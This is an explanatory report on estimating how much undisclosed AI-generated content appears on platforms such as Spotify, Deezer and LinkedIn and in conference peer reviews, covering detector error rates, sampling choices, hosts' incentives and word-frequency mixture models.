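# Measuring Undisclosed AI Use When Hosts Have Little Reason to Look

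## What is being counted, and why hosts rarely count it

Since late 2022, anyone with a web browser has been able to use AI to write text, draw images and compose music. People now use it to produce books, songs, social media posts, scientific papers and peer reviews, and much of this material carries no notice that AI helped make it. Some people also use AI systems, without disclosing it, for purposes the makers prohibit, such as fraud. Estimating how much undisclosed use occurs is partly a statistical problem, because no test recognises AI-made material without error, and partly a problem of incentives, because the organisations with the best data seldom benefit from publishing an estimate.

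The music service Spotify is a fairly typical case. It allows people to upload and earn money from tracks made with AI tools (Tubefilter, 2026), and since April 2026 artists have been able to add a credit for AI vocals, lyrics or production. The credits are voluntary, and Spotify warns that "the absence of a credit doesn't mean AI wasn't used." The company has the means to look for undisclosed use, since *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) reports that its filters already draw on several outside AI-detection tools. Yet the headline figures in its October 2026 update, more than 75 million tracks removed as slop or spam and a further 50 million kept out of recommendations, don't give the share of music on Spotify that is AI-made. Spam includes duplicates and artificially short tracks that may involve no AI, and an AI-made song that breaks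 no rule isn't counted. Spotify had also announced a figure of 75 million a year earlier, for the twelve months to September 2025, so the number doesn't show whether the problem is growing.

### The terms

A host is the organisation whose service carries the content or use that someone wants to measure, such as Spotify, Amazon's bookshop, a scientific journal, a conference that collects papers and reviews, or an AI company whose customers type requests into its chatbot. Undisclosed AI use means AI-generated or AI-edited material whose audience does not learn that AI was involved, whether or not any rule required disclosure. Misuse is use of an AI service that breaks its provider's rules or the law, such as writing scam messages or hacking into computers. A novelist who has a chatbot write a chapter without telling readers is an undisclosed user but probably not a misuser. A criminal who asks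 a chatbot to find holes in a company's network is misusing it even if no audience sees the result.

Prevalence is the true share of a defined population that has some property, so it depends on how the population is defined. Deezer, a French streaming service that runs its own AI detector on incoming music, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to the company press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The same tracks draw only 1% to 3% of streams. A later release, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), adds that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one such track in their playlists. These figures are compatible because each has a different denominator, or total: tracks delivered, streams played, or new users.

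Undisclosed AI use, as defined here, covers fully generated and AI-edited work. A model produces fully generated work from a request, and a person changes little afterwards. AI-edited work begins as a person's draft, which a model then rewrites, translates or polishes, so some of the final words are the model's. The definition leaves out AI-assisted work, in which a person consults a model for ideas, background or criticism but writes the final version alone, since this seldom leaves anything in the finished text for a detector to find. Hosts define these categories differently. Amazon's rule for self-published books classes a human draft refined with AI tools as "AI-assisted" and does not ask for a declaration, so a heavily polished novel can count as AI-edited here and still comply with Amazon's rule. Spotify declines to draw a single line and calls AI use "a spectrum, not a binary". A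 share of "AI books" or "AI songs" is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher says which kinds of work it includes.

### Undisclosed does not always mean forbidden

Artists on Spotify break no rule when they leave the AI credit blank. Amazon, however, requires authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations. Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, compared archived copies of the page and reported that the rule has not changed since September 2023 (*95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023*, 2026). But authors make the declaration to Amazon, and the rule does not oblige anyone to pass it on to buyers, so a properly declared book can still be undisclosed to its readers.

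*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' written policies, found that many platforms that require a public label respond to a violation by adding the label themselves, with no further penalty. Five platforms (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube) have strike policies for people who repeatedly fail to disclose. An estimate of undisclosed AI use is therefore not an estimate of cheating, which would also depend on which items fell under a rule at the time and what that rule required.

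### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

A detector is software that judges whether a language model wrote or edited a text. Its sensitivity is the share of AI items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human items it wrongly flags. Detectors for music and images use other signals, but they also miss some AI items and wrongly flag some human ones. Suppose a host has 1,000 texts, 10 of them AI-written, and runs a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The detector would flag about 9 AI texts and 20 human ones.

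| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Human texts | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| All texts | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

The detector finds nine of the ten AI texts. It also flags about 20 human texts, because 2% of 990 is 19.8. Only nine of the 29 flagged texts are AI, so more than two in three accusations would be false. The flag rate, the share of all items that the detector marks before any correction, is 2.9%, nearly three times the true prevalence of 1%.

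Nothing is wrong with the detector here. Human texts outnumber AI texts by 99 to one, so a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small one. Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 texts are AI. The same detector flags 270 of them and 14 of the 700 human texts, and about 95% of its flags are right. The general relation is

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

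With these error rates, most flags are false whenever prevalence is below about 2.2%. The flag rate overstates prevalence when fewer than one text in six is AI and understates it when more are, so 300 AI texts in 1,000 yield a flag rate of 28.4%. A host with no AI text would still have 2% of its texts flagged. Small published shares are especially suspect for this reason. Deezer's figure of 1% to 3% of streams is informative only if its detector wrongly flags far less than 2% of human music.

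The table also shows the difference between identifying AI texts and estimating their share, which people often confuse. A host that wants to punish somebody needs to know which nine of the 29 flagged texts are AI-written, and the detector cannot identify them. A host that wants only the share and knows both of the detector's error rates can estimate from the 29 flags that there are roughly ten AI texts, without accusing anyone.

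### What a host risks by looking

Revenue is the most obvious reason hosts rarely count AI-made material. A host that charges for uploads, or earns more as its catalogue and audience grow, loses business when it turns such material away. DistroKid, which sends independent musicians' recordings to streaming services, offers its customers unlimited uploads. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reports that court filings put its deliveries to one large service at nearly 12 million tracks in six months, more than half of everything that service received. Such a company has no commercial reason to discover that a large part of its volume is unwelcome. Streaming services have a weaker version of the same motive. They generally divide a pool of money among rights holders in proportion to streams, so when spam dilutes the pool, as Spotify says it can, most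 of the loss falls on other musicians and not on the service.

A host that publishes a rate also creates bad publicity for itself. Fortune (2026) recalls the debate about transparency that followed when the Velvet Sundown's streams took off in 2025 and the band turned out to be fake, but that debate was about one band. A percentage invites stories about the whole service. Deezer's 57% concerns people who arrived from other platforms, so the embarrassment falls largely on its competitors.

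The legal risk is less obvious and may matter more. Many laws treat a company that knew of a problem more harshly than one that did not, and a host that writes a rule and then detects breaches of it has to explain why it left them up. Universal Music's lawsuit against DistroKid, filed in September 2026, depends partly on what DistroKid knew. *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026) reports Universal's allegation that DistroKid kept sending a track to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. Universal also says the suit is not about clearly labeled AI music. DistroKid asked the court on December 4 to dismiss the case and called the claim that its filtering is inadequate "flat-out wrong".

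A host that counts AI use creates a record that other parties can demand, even if the host has done nothing wrong. Universal and Sony have asked a federal court in Manhattan to make DistroKid hand over monthly totals of the tracks its AI detector analysed and flagged, together with the royalties they earned. The labels want the figures for a separate case against Suno, which makes song-generating software. Neither DistroKid nor Apple, which began running an AI-music detector in March 2026, is a party to that case. According to PayAuthors' *Apple asks a court to quash Suno's deposition subpoena* (2026), Apple has answered six subpoenas from the labels and Suno over more than a year, handing over material that includes track-level data, sworn declarations about the detector and a spreadsheet of Suno-made songs with their play counts. In October it asked a court to block a demand for live testimony,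 and it kept its declarations out of the public filing. A company lawyer who saw this could reasonably advise a client not to start counting, though Apple's experience also shows that counting is feasible.

Expense is another obstacle. Detection software is cheap compared with the work that follows, because people must review the flags and those wrongly accused need a way to appeal. The table above shows how many of them there can be. Of the platforms in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, only Medium says explicitly that human reviewers help to identify AI material, and only Pinterest and Vimeo offer an appeal to people whose own work was labeled as AI by mistake. Houghton reports that DistroKid's recent clean-up sometimes purged legitimate human artists, who then waited on slow customer support. These costs come mainly from enforcement, so a host could avoid most of them by measuring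 a random sample and taking no action against individuals. This weakens cost as an excuse for publishing no rate.

A host also has to consider rivals that do not look for AI use, or appear not to. If one service screens strictly, uploaders move to another, and if only one service publishes a rate, it appears to have a worse problem than its rivals. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, sorts the music services into those that detect AI use (Deezer and Tidal) and those that rely mostly on what uploaders or distributors declare (Spotify, Apple and Amazon). Apple's court filing and Spotify's use of outside detection tools suggest that this division is too simple. At least some services in the second group also run detectors, and they differ from Deezer mainly in how much they publish.

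### Why some hosts look anyway

Hosts also have commercial reasons to look for AI content. Advertisers pay to reach people and have little use for bots. Deezer says that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which gives any service that pays by the stream a reason to detect such tracks. Spam takes up storage, processing and staff time. Hosts also have reputations to protect. In the Ipsos survey that Deezer commissioned, with 9,000 respondents in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on AI music, and 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully generated tracks. Unwanted material also makes search results and recommendations worse. Spotify found that the tracks its listeners skipped or ignored were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam.

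These pressures reward a host for removing or hiding bad material, which it can do without learning the share. Amazon publishes no figure for AI-written books, but in September 2026 it cut the number of titles a self-publishing author may upload to two per format per week. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) describes the cut as a response to AI-generated content. The cap works equally well whether AI accounts for 5% of new books or 50%. Spotify's filter similarly uses listener behaviour and upload patterns as well as AI detection, and it produces a list of tracks to demote. When AI companies report how many accounts they have banned, they are measuring enforcement rather than prevalence. Deezer does publish rates, but it also licenses its detector to other companies, and high rates help advertise it. Its figures are not wrong for that reason, but the most forthcoming host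 in music has a commercial interest in what they show.

### Why users keep quiet

Hosts could learn a good deal by asking creators whether they used AI, if creators had no reason to conceal it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), an economic analysis of disclosure rules, models creators as weighing how the audience will react against the chance that the platform will catch and penalise them. Both considerations often favour silence. In the Ipsos survey, 54% of respondents found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. These stated opinions may exaggerate what listeners would do, but they still give artists a reason not to disclose. Listeners are also unlikely to expose them. In the previous year's edition, 97% of participants failed a blind test that asked them to tell two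 AI songs from a human one.

Some hosts add their own penalties. Spotify lets an artist declare that a profile is an "AI Persona", an invented performer with no real person behind the name, and leaves such personas out of its recommendations by default. It also labels undeclared personas, but it is starting with profiles above a certain audience size, so small accounts that declare themselves lose recommendations they could probably keep for now by not disclosing. Tidal keeps tracks that it identifies as almost completely AI-generated but pays nothing for them. Spotify promises not to demote tracks for carrying AI credits, and it receives tens of thousands of those credits a day, which suggests that people will disclose AI use when they have little to lose. The total is still only a minimum estimate of AI use, and the people missing from it are likely to be those with the most to lose by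 disclosing.

### The work of estimating a hidden share

Estimating a rate that the host does not publish involves five tasks. The first is to define the count: which kinds of AI involvement, in which population, over what period and against which denominator. The second is to draw a sample. The researcher draws it from a sampling frame, a list or other source of items, which limits what the result can describe. A sample of songs from search results, for example, provides little evidence about songs that nobody plays.

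Researchers can measure undisclosed AI use by running a detector, looking for shifts in word frequencies across thousands of texts, surveying users, or planting a honeypot, which is bait that only the behaviour being measured would trigger. Each method needs checking against material where the answer is known. The usual check is a negative control, a set of texts from before 2022 that almost certainly contain no chatbot writing, so nearly every flag among them is a false positive.

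The remaining task is to get access, which in practice constrains all the others. Only Spotify has the full list of what arrives on its platform and how often each track plays. An outsider can collect what is publicly visible, persuade the host to share its records, or rely on a law that requires the host to share them. The record labels are seeking access through the courts, but as parties to a lawsuit they have a direct claim on the evidence, which most researchers lack.

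## Choosing what to count and drawing the sample: AI text on social media

In 2026, three companies that sell AI detectors published estimates of how much of the writing on LinkedIn is AI-generated. Pangram's figure in July was about 41%, Originality.ai's in August was 81.2%, and GPTZero's in December was 42%. Much of the difference comes from choices the companies made before they ran a detector, about what to count and which posts to sample, rather than from changes in AI use on LinkedIn.

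### Decisions that fix the figure in advance

A study can count posts, authors or views. On Reddit, a network of topic forums called subreddits, even the choice between posts and comments matters a lot. Pangram's chief executive, Spero (2026), reported in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* that AI wrote 11.6% of the top-level Reddit posts the company scanned. But 98.1% of the replies were human-written, and replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, so the rate for Reddit as a whole was 4.4%. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) looked at authors and traced all the machine-written Reddit comments it detected to about 2% of active users.

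A researcher also has to choose between the stock, meaning everything on a site at one moment, and the items people added during some period. Fortune (2026) describes a Pew Research Center study in which 10% of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third. The stock includes years of older writing, so its AI share changes slowly when people start writing differently. Social media estimates nearly always concern recent posts, so they are not comparable with a figure for the whole web.

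Detectors need a certain amount of text, so every study here discards short posts. The cut-off affects the measured share of AI text because detectors rarely flag short posts. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет мёртв, но продолжает писать посты*, reports that GPTZero flagged 5% of posts under 300 characters, 28% of those of 600 to 1,000, 38% of those of 1,000 to 2,000, and 26% of those above 5,000. People may write short posts by hand more often, or the detector may miss more of the short AI ones. In either case, a study that drops short posts will usually report a higher share, and its result describes only the posts that remain. La Cava and colleagues kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million.

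The threshold is the score at which a detector labels text "AI". Pangram sorts text into human, fully AI-generated and mixed. Of the long articles its users saw on X, formerly Twitter, Pangram classified 23.9% as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as mixed, so the share of AI articles is 24% or 47%, depending on whether mixed articles count.

Lastly, a researcher can weight every item equally, to describe what people write, or by how many people saw it, to describe what they read. The gap between Deezer's shares of deliveries and of streams shows how much the two results can differ.

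### Random, stratified and convenience samples

In a simple random sample, every item in the sampling frame has the same chance of selection. The share found in the sample will differ a little from the share in the frame by luck, and the margin of error measures how much:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share in the sample and n is the number of items. In about 95 samples out of 100, the true share lies within this distance of the sample's share. For Originality.ai's 81.2% of 5,000 posts, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.812 × 0.188 / 5,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. Had the company drawn those posts at random from all LinkedIn posts, and had its detector made no errors, the true share would almost certainly lie between 80% and 83%. To halve the margin it would need four times as many posts.

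The formula accounts only for sampling error. It assumes a random sample from the right frame and ignores detector error. It also understates sampling error when posts are clustered, since ten posts by one author carry less information than ten posts by ten authors.

A stratified sample divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws from each separately. This guarantees enough items from small groups, but the researcher must then weight each group by its share of the population. Suppose one post in five on a site is long, and detectors flag 41% of long posts and 30% of short ones. A researcher who samples equal numbers of each will find 35.5% overall. Weighting long posts at 20% and short ones at 80% gives the correct figure for the site, 32.2%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for the open web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampling six tiers of websites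 separately and weighting each tier by its number of pages.

A convenience sample consists of whatever the researcher could reach. All three LinkedIn estimates use convenience samples, because nobody outside the company has a full list of posts to sample from. A convenience sample of 43 million posts has a negligible margin of error, but it may not represent the posts the researcher wants to measure.

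### Three figures for LinkedIn

Pangram's sample of 1,002,627 posts covers five platforms, and about a third of the posts came from LinkedIn. Pangram collected them from people who had installed its Chrome extension, which checks posts as the user scrolls, and had agreed to share the results. The 41% rate applies only to LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words. For posts of 50 to 250 words the rate was 30%, according to the table that The Decoder reproduced. Spero's other figures imply an even lower rate of about 26% for LinkedIn as a whole, if LinkedIn supplied a third of the items and 62% of the flags, and Pangram flagged 13.8% of all items. The published shares do not fit together exactly, but the rate for all LinkedIn posts of 50 words or more would be well below 41%.

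GPTZero collected its 43 million posts from nine platforms, again through a browser extension. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports that 42% of LinkedIn posts were labeled AI from July to October. The near agreement with Pangram is partly a coincidence, since Pangram counted long posts in spring and GPTZero counted posts of most lengths in summer and autumn. Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports that GPTZero's LinkedIn rate rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, so the later date may account for much of the difference.

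GPTZero's trend for social media as a whole is less reliable than its trend for LinkedIn because the set of platforms changed. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, explains that the early figure of 10% was an average over LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the 19% for July also included Facebook and YouTube.

For its *LinkedIn AI Content Study* (2026), Originality.ai used searches instead of feeds. It ran 90 searches by date across nine topics and collected ten pages of results from each. It removed duplicates, posts under 100 words and posts with the wrong date, and chose 5,000 posts before looking at any detector scores. Its detector classed 4,061 of them as "Likely AI".

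| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of posts | Feeds of users who opted in | Feeds of extension users | 90 searches on nine topics |
| Period | April to June 2026 | July to October 2026 | July 2026 |
| Length | Over 250 words | All but the shortest | At least 100 words |
| Counted as AI | Fully AI-generated | Labeled AI, not mixed | "Likely AI", with a "15% AI Allowance" |
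| LinkedIn share | 41% | 42% | 81.2% |

Differences in text length explain little of the gap between the three estimates. Pangram used the highest length cut-off, yet its figure was half of Originality.ai's. In GPTZero's data for social media as a whole, the AI share did not exceed 38% in any length band.

The threshold is a more likely explanation. Originality.ai's "15% AI Allowance" appears to mean that a post counts as Likely AI once more than about 15% of it reads as AI, which would include many human drafts polished by a chatbot. Pangram's 41% excludes such posts. If mixed posts were as common among long LinkedIn posts as among X articles, adding them would raise Pangram's figure to about 64%.

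The choice of threshold alone can greatly change an estimate of AI use. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words with EditLens, a detector that sorts text into four classes from human-written to AI-generated. The AI-generated class held 23.16% of the posts and the human-written class held 15.3%, so a researcher who counted every post with some sign of AI would report nearly 85%. The range between 23% and 85% is wide enough to include all three companies' figures. The looser threshold counts a great deal of human writing as AI, since 58% of the pre-ChatGPT LinkedIn posts they scored also fell outside the human-written class. Originality.ai uses a different detector, which may do better, but its threshold also needs to be tested on posts from before ChatGPT.

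The frame probably matters too. A search returns the posts that LinkedIn's software ranks highest for a topic, and AI use varies by topic. Wu and colleagues found that the fifth of authors who used AI most wrote more about labour and employment than the fifth who used it least (18.9% of their posts against 12.3%) and less about politics (1.6% against 5.9%). Searching nine business topics could therefore raise the AI share without any change in the detector. PPC Land reports that Originality.ai itself got a much lower figure from another frame, classing as Likely AI 53.7% of 3,368 long posts published in 2025 by 99 influential profiles. Those posts are also older, so the drop from 81.2% cannot be attributed to the frame alone. Working out how much each factor contributes to the gap would require running one detector, at one threshold, on all three samples.

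### What the feeds of opt-in users represent

Browser extensions record the posts that people actually come across, which a search or a crawl of the web cannot do. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* cites this as an advantage of Pangram's data. Earlier studies of AI on the web did not rule out that hardly anybody was reading the AI pages.

Neither Pangram's nor GPTZero's headline figure is weighted by views. Pangram counts each post once, however many of its users saw it, and GPTZero's 43 million distinct posts come from nearly 69 million scans. A popular post is more likely to enter either sample, but it counts the same as an obscure one. Each figure therefore falls somewhere between the AI-generated share of posts written and the AI-generated share of posts read.

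The people in the sample are also unusual. They browse in Chrome, they wanted a tool that marks AI text, and in Pangram's case they agreed to share their data. Spero told 404 Media that his figures are probably a "lower bound", because such people care more than average about AI posts and are more likely to mute or block those who write them. James Noll, a software engineer and user interviewed by Bloomberg, does not open posts that the tool flags. If LinkedIn's ranking software learns from what people open, the tool gradually changes the feed it is measuring.

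Spero's argument is plausible, but people may also install a detector because their feeds are already full of AI writing, in which case the sample would overstate what an ordinary member encounters. Where the extension's users and their contacts live could bias the estimate in either direction, since Wu and colleagues found higher average AI scores among authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain. The extension also misses whatever people read in LinkedIn's phone app. Pangram and GPTZero could test part of this by comparing the rate of AI writing in each user's feed on the first day with the rate in later weeks. A falling rate would suggest that users were clearing AI out of their feeds. A higher first-day rate than that of members recruited at random would suggest that people whose feeds contain more AI writing are more likely to install the extension.

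Comparisons between platforms within one of these samples are more reliable than the sample's absolute percentages, because many of the biases affect every platform. Both companies find the highest share of AI text on LinkedIn and about 4% to 5% on Reddit. GPTZero acknowledges that its results depend on who uses the extension and what their feeds contain, so applying 42% to everything on LinkedIn would be a mistake.

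### What academic researchers found on LinkedIn and Reddit

For each month from June 2025 to February 2026, Wu and colleagues randomly sampled up to 200,000 posts from a commercial database of public LinkedIn activity. They then collected other posts that each author had recently written, commented on or reacted to. This second step favours popular posts, since a post with thousands of reactions is much more likely to be collected than a post with three. About 12% of the 995,629 items are repeat copies of the same post, which the researchers removed for their statistical models. The 23.16% in the top class is therefore not an unbiased estimate of the share across LinkedIn, and 6.56% of the pre-ChatGPT posts also landed in that class.

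The researchers mainly studied engagement, measured as reactions plus comments. Among posts by the same author, a 0.1 rise in the AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more engagement. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of this association, chiefly that AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links. The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose scores rose by at least 0.1 received 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting period than in the first, and posted 10.7% more often. The study is observational, so these increases may have come from authors trying harder to gain an audience and taking up AI at the same time.

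These results suggest roughly how weighting by exposure would change the estimate. An increase of 1.5% for each 0.1 comes to about 16% across the whole scale. If 23% of posts are AI-generated and each draws 16% more engagement than a human post, AI posts would collect about 26% of all engagement. The 16% is a high estimate, because few posts differ by the full length of the scale. Reactions are not views, and LinkedIn has since said it is reducing the reach of generic AI-sounding posts, but on this evidence the choice of weights matters much less than the choice of threshold for LinkedIn, while for Deezer it matters much more.

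La Cava and colleagues instead selected 51 subreddits by hand from the 1,000 with the most subscribers, to represent five kinds of community, and collected every post and comment from 2022 to 2024. Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, compares the probability that a small language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions, since machine-written text tends to be more probable than its variants. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave at least a 0.99 probability that it was. The share was small in most communities and peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers in February 2023, 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience. In r/politics it never exceeded 1.28%.

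The researchers call their estimate very conservative and say that lowering the threshold to 0.95 would double it. It covers 51 large, hand-picked communities, which they do not present as representative of Reddit. The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is questionable because the detector flagged comments there before ChatGPT existed. The researchers found that these comments were repetitive and unpunctuated, and attributed them to earlier text-generating tools. Some may simply reflect how teenagers and spammers write, in which case the peak is partly made up of false positives.

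Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt to track AI writing across social platforms, reported in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*. They gathered about 2.4 million posts from three platforms, dated January 2022 to October 2024, built a benchmark of known human and AI text, and chose the detector that scored best on it, which they named OSM-Det. La Cava and colleagues summarise the results as roughly 40% AI text on Medium and the question site Quora, and about 2.5% among 982,000 Reddit posts. The low share on Reddit has held up reasonably well. The Medium figure is higher than the 2026 estimates of 28% to 31% from Pangram and 33% from GPTZero. Either AI writing on Medium has declined since 2024, which would be surprising, or the detectors and samples differ too much to show a trend.

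Older detectors may be unreliable on social media text. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tests detectors on single social media posts and reports AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.681 and OSM-Det 0.603, although OSM-Det had reached 0.999 on another benchmark. Text from social bots is a hard case, and La Cava and colleagues kept only long comments, which are easier to judge. Still, the result shows that a detector's benchmark score may be a poor guide to its performance on a particular platform.

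### Sellers gain from high figures, hosts from low ones

Companies that sell AI detection benefit when people believe AI text is everywhere. GPTZero's *AI Vision* page, which promotes the company's browser extension, says that "14.4% of the internet is AI". The figure comes from posts the company scanned, mostly on a handful of social platforms. The page also counts down the roughly five years until the internet is "100% AI", assuming current growth continues. Press coverage can spread figures that serve these companies' interests. 404 Media disclosed that Pangram had formerly advertised with it, but few readers of a headline percentage will learn who produced it or why.

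LinkedIn has the opposite interest and publishes a different kind of number. In July, an executive announced that the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day and had stopped "billions" of other attempts in a couple of months, Fortune reported. Like Spotify's removal totals, these counts have no denominator and do not give the share of AI writing among the posts that remain. Asked about Pangram's findings, a spokesperson said LinkedIn works to reduce low-quality content, but did not give a rate.

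Neither interest proves a number wrong. A reader can check for bias by asking which way the choices of unit, length, threshold and weighting each move the result. Pangram's headline figure of 41% excludes short posts, which raises it, and mixed posts, which lowers it. The company also reported that Reddit replies are almost entirely human, which doesn't help its sales. Originality.ai's settings mostly raise its figure, which is higher than the others and needs more support, though the company deserves credit for stating its method and fixing the sample before scoring it.

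The most useful question for a detector's seller is how many posts from before ChatGPT the detector flags on the same platform with the same settings. Pangram states a false-positive rate of 0.01%, according to PPC Land, but a general rate can't replace a test on old LinkedIn posts. Wu and colleagues obtained more than 200,000 such posts from a data company, so they are available. The equivalent question for a host is what share of views went to AI posts after its filters had run, with the threshold stated.

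A third estimate from a source with no product to sell also helps, though full independence is hard to find. Wu and colleagues had public funding, but two of them work at the company Artificial Societies, and Pangram helped develop the detector they used. Their estimate of 23% is lower than Pangram's 30% for short LinkedIn posts, but it covers earlier posts, so the two don't conflict.

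## Estimating a share from word frequencies: AI text in peer reviews

The three LinkedIn estimates came from detectors, which judge posts one at a time. A researcher who wants only the share of AI text in a collection can skip those judgements. AI models use some words far more often than people do, so these words become more frequent across the collection as the share of AI text rises.

### The mixture model

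Suppose that a word occurs in 1% of the sentences people write and in 12% of those an AI model writes, and that it occurs in 3% of the sentences in the target, the collection under study. If α is the share of the target's sentences that AI wrote, then

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency.

Here 3% = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 12%, which gives

α = (observed − human) / (AI − human) = (3 − 1) / (12 − 1) ≈ 18%.

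A single word gives only a rough answer. If the target has 1,000 sentences, 30 of them contain the word, and the margin of error on that 3% is about one percentage point. The AI share could then lie anywhere between about 9% and 28%. Researchers therefore use hundreds of words at once and choose α by maximum likelihood: they look for the value of α that makes the words actually found in the target most probable. With one word, this gives the same result as the formula. The expected count is 10 sentences if α is zero and 65 if α is 50%, and a count of 30 is most probable when α is 18%. With many words, the researcher maximises

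log-likelihood(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)],

where the sum runs over every sentence x in the target, P(x) is the probability of that sentence's words in human writing, and Q(x) is their probability in AI writing. A sentence whose words are equally probable in both has no effect on the estimate.

### Peer reviews at AI conferences

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) applied this model to peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal decides whether to accept it. Several AI conferences post their reviews on a public website, OpenReview, so outsiders can study them without the host's help.

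The researchers first built reference texts. For human writing, they used 40,132 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 editions of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all written before ChatGPT was released. For AI writing, they gave GPT-4 the papers and the instructions that reviewers receive and had it write reviews.

Next they measured the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contained each adjective. They multiplied the frequencies within each group to get P(x) and Q(x) for a whole sentence. This assumes that adjectives occur independently of one another, which is untrue but keeps the calculation manageable. They chose adjectives because nouns, verbs and adverbs gave less stable results, and they removed the technical keywords that authors had listed for their papers.

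They first tested the method on mixtures of known composition, combining ICLR 2023 reviews, which also predate ChatGPT, with AI reviews that made up 0% to 25% of the total. Liang's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), gives the results alongside those of two harder tests. In one, the AI reference texts came from the older GPT-3.5, while the AI reviews in the mixture came from GPT-4. In the other, a model produced the AI reviews by reducing human reviews to outlines and then expanding them again.

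| True AI share | Estimate, GPT-4 reference | Estimate, GPT-3.5 reference | Estimate, expanded outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 28.9% | 22.7% |

With a suitable reference, the estimate stayed within two percentage points of the truth. The top row, the negative control, shows that an estimate of 1% or 2% is compatible with no AI text. Fast-DetectGPT, the detector that La Cava and colleagues used on Reddit, did far worse on the same mixtures. It flagged 11.3% of sentences when none were AI-written and 12.1% when a quarter were, so its flag rate was almost useless for estimating the true share. The test used single sentences, which are much shorter than the texts detectors are usually given.

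The last step was to estimate α for reviews after ChatGPT's release. The estimated AI share was 10.6% at ICLR 2024, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023 (another large machine-learning conference), 6.5% at CoRL 2023 (robotics) and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023 (language processing). For the first three, estimates for the previous year's reviews were 1.6% to 2.4%. The share in reviews from 15 journals in the *Nature* family rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%, which is within the method's error. The journal comparison is limited because the data cover only accepted papers, and reviewers may have written some of those reports before ChatGPT existed.

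These figures cover the first year of ChatGPT and are weak evidence about reviewing today. They are also shares of sentences, so an estimate of 10.6% could mean that about one reviewer in ten generated a whole review or that many more generated a paragraph.

The published margins of error, ±0.2 points for ICLR and ±0.5 for EMNLP, cover only sampling error. The choice of which words to count changes the estimate more. For ICLR 2024, Liang's dissertation reports 9.1% with adverbs, 12.5% with nouns and 13.5% with verbs, and 16.3% when the unit of analysis is the whole review instead of the sentence. For EMNLP, estimates range from 11.7% to 25.5% across parts of speech. The evidence for a sharp rise is strong, but the figure for any one conference is uncertain by several points.

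### What the estimates show about reviewers

Since the method needs only a large enough set of sentences, researchers can sort reviews into groups and estimate α for each. At ICLR 2024, the AI share was 11.3% in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and 8.8% in earlier ones. The share varied much more with how often reviewers replied to the authors' responses, from 13.3% among those who never replied to 3.6% among those who replied four or more times. It was 6.5% in reviews containing "et al.", which the researchers took as a sign that a review cited other work, and 12.8% in the rest. Reviewers who reported low confidence used somewhat more AI text.

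The researchers make no causal claim about these patterns. Overwork, for example, may lead a reviewer both to use a chatbot and to skip the discussion. But the patterns make it less likely that the rise is a statistical accident, because there is no obvious reason a general change in academic vocabulary would be concentrated among reviewers who don't reply.

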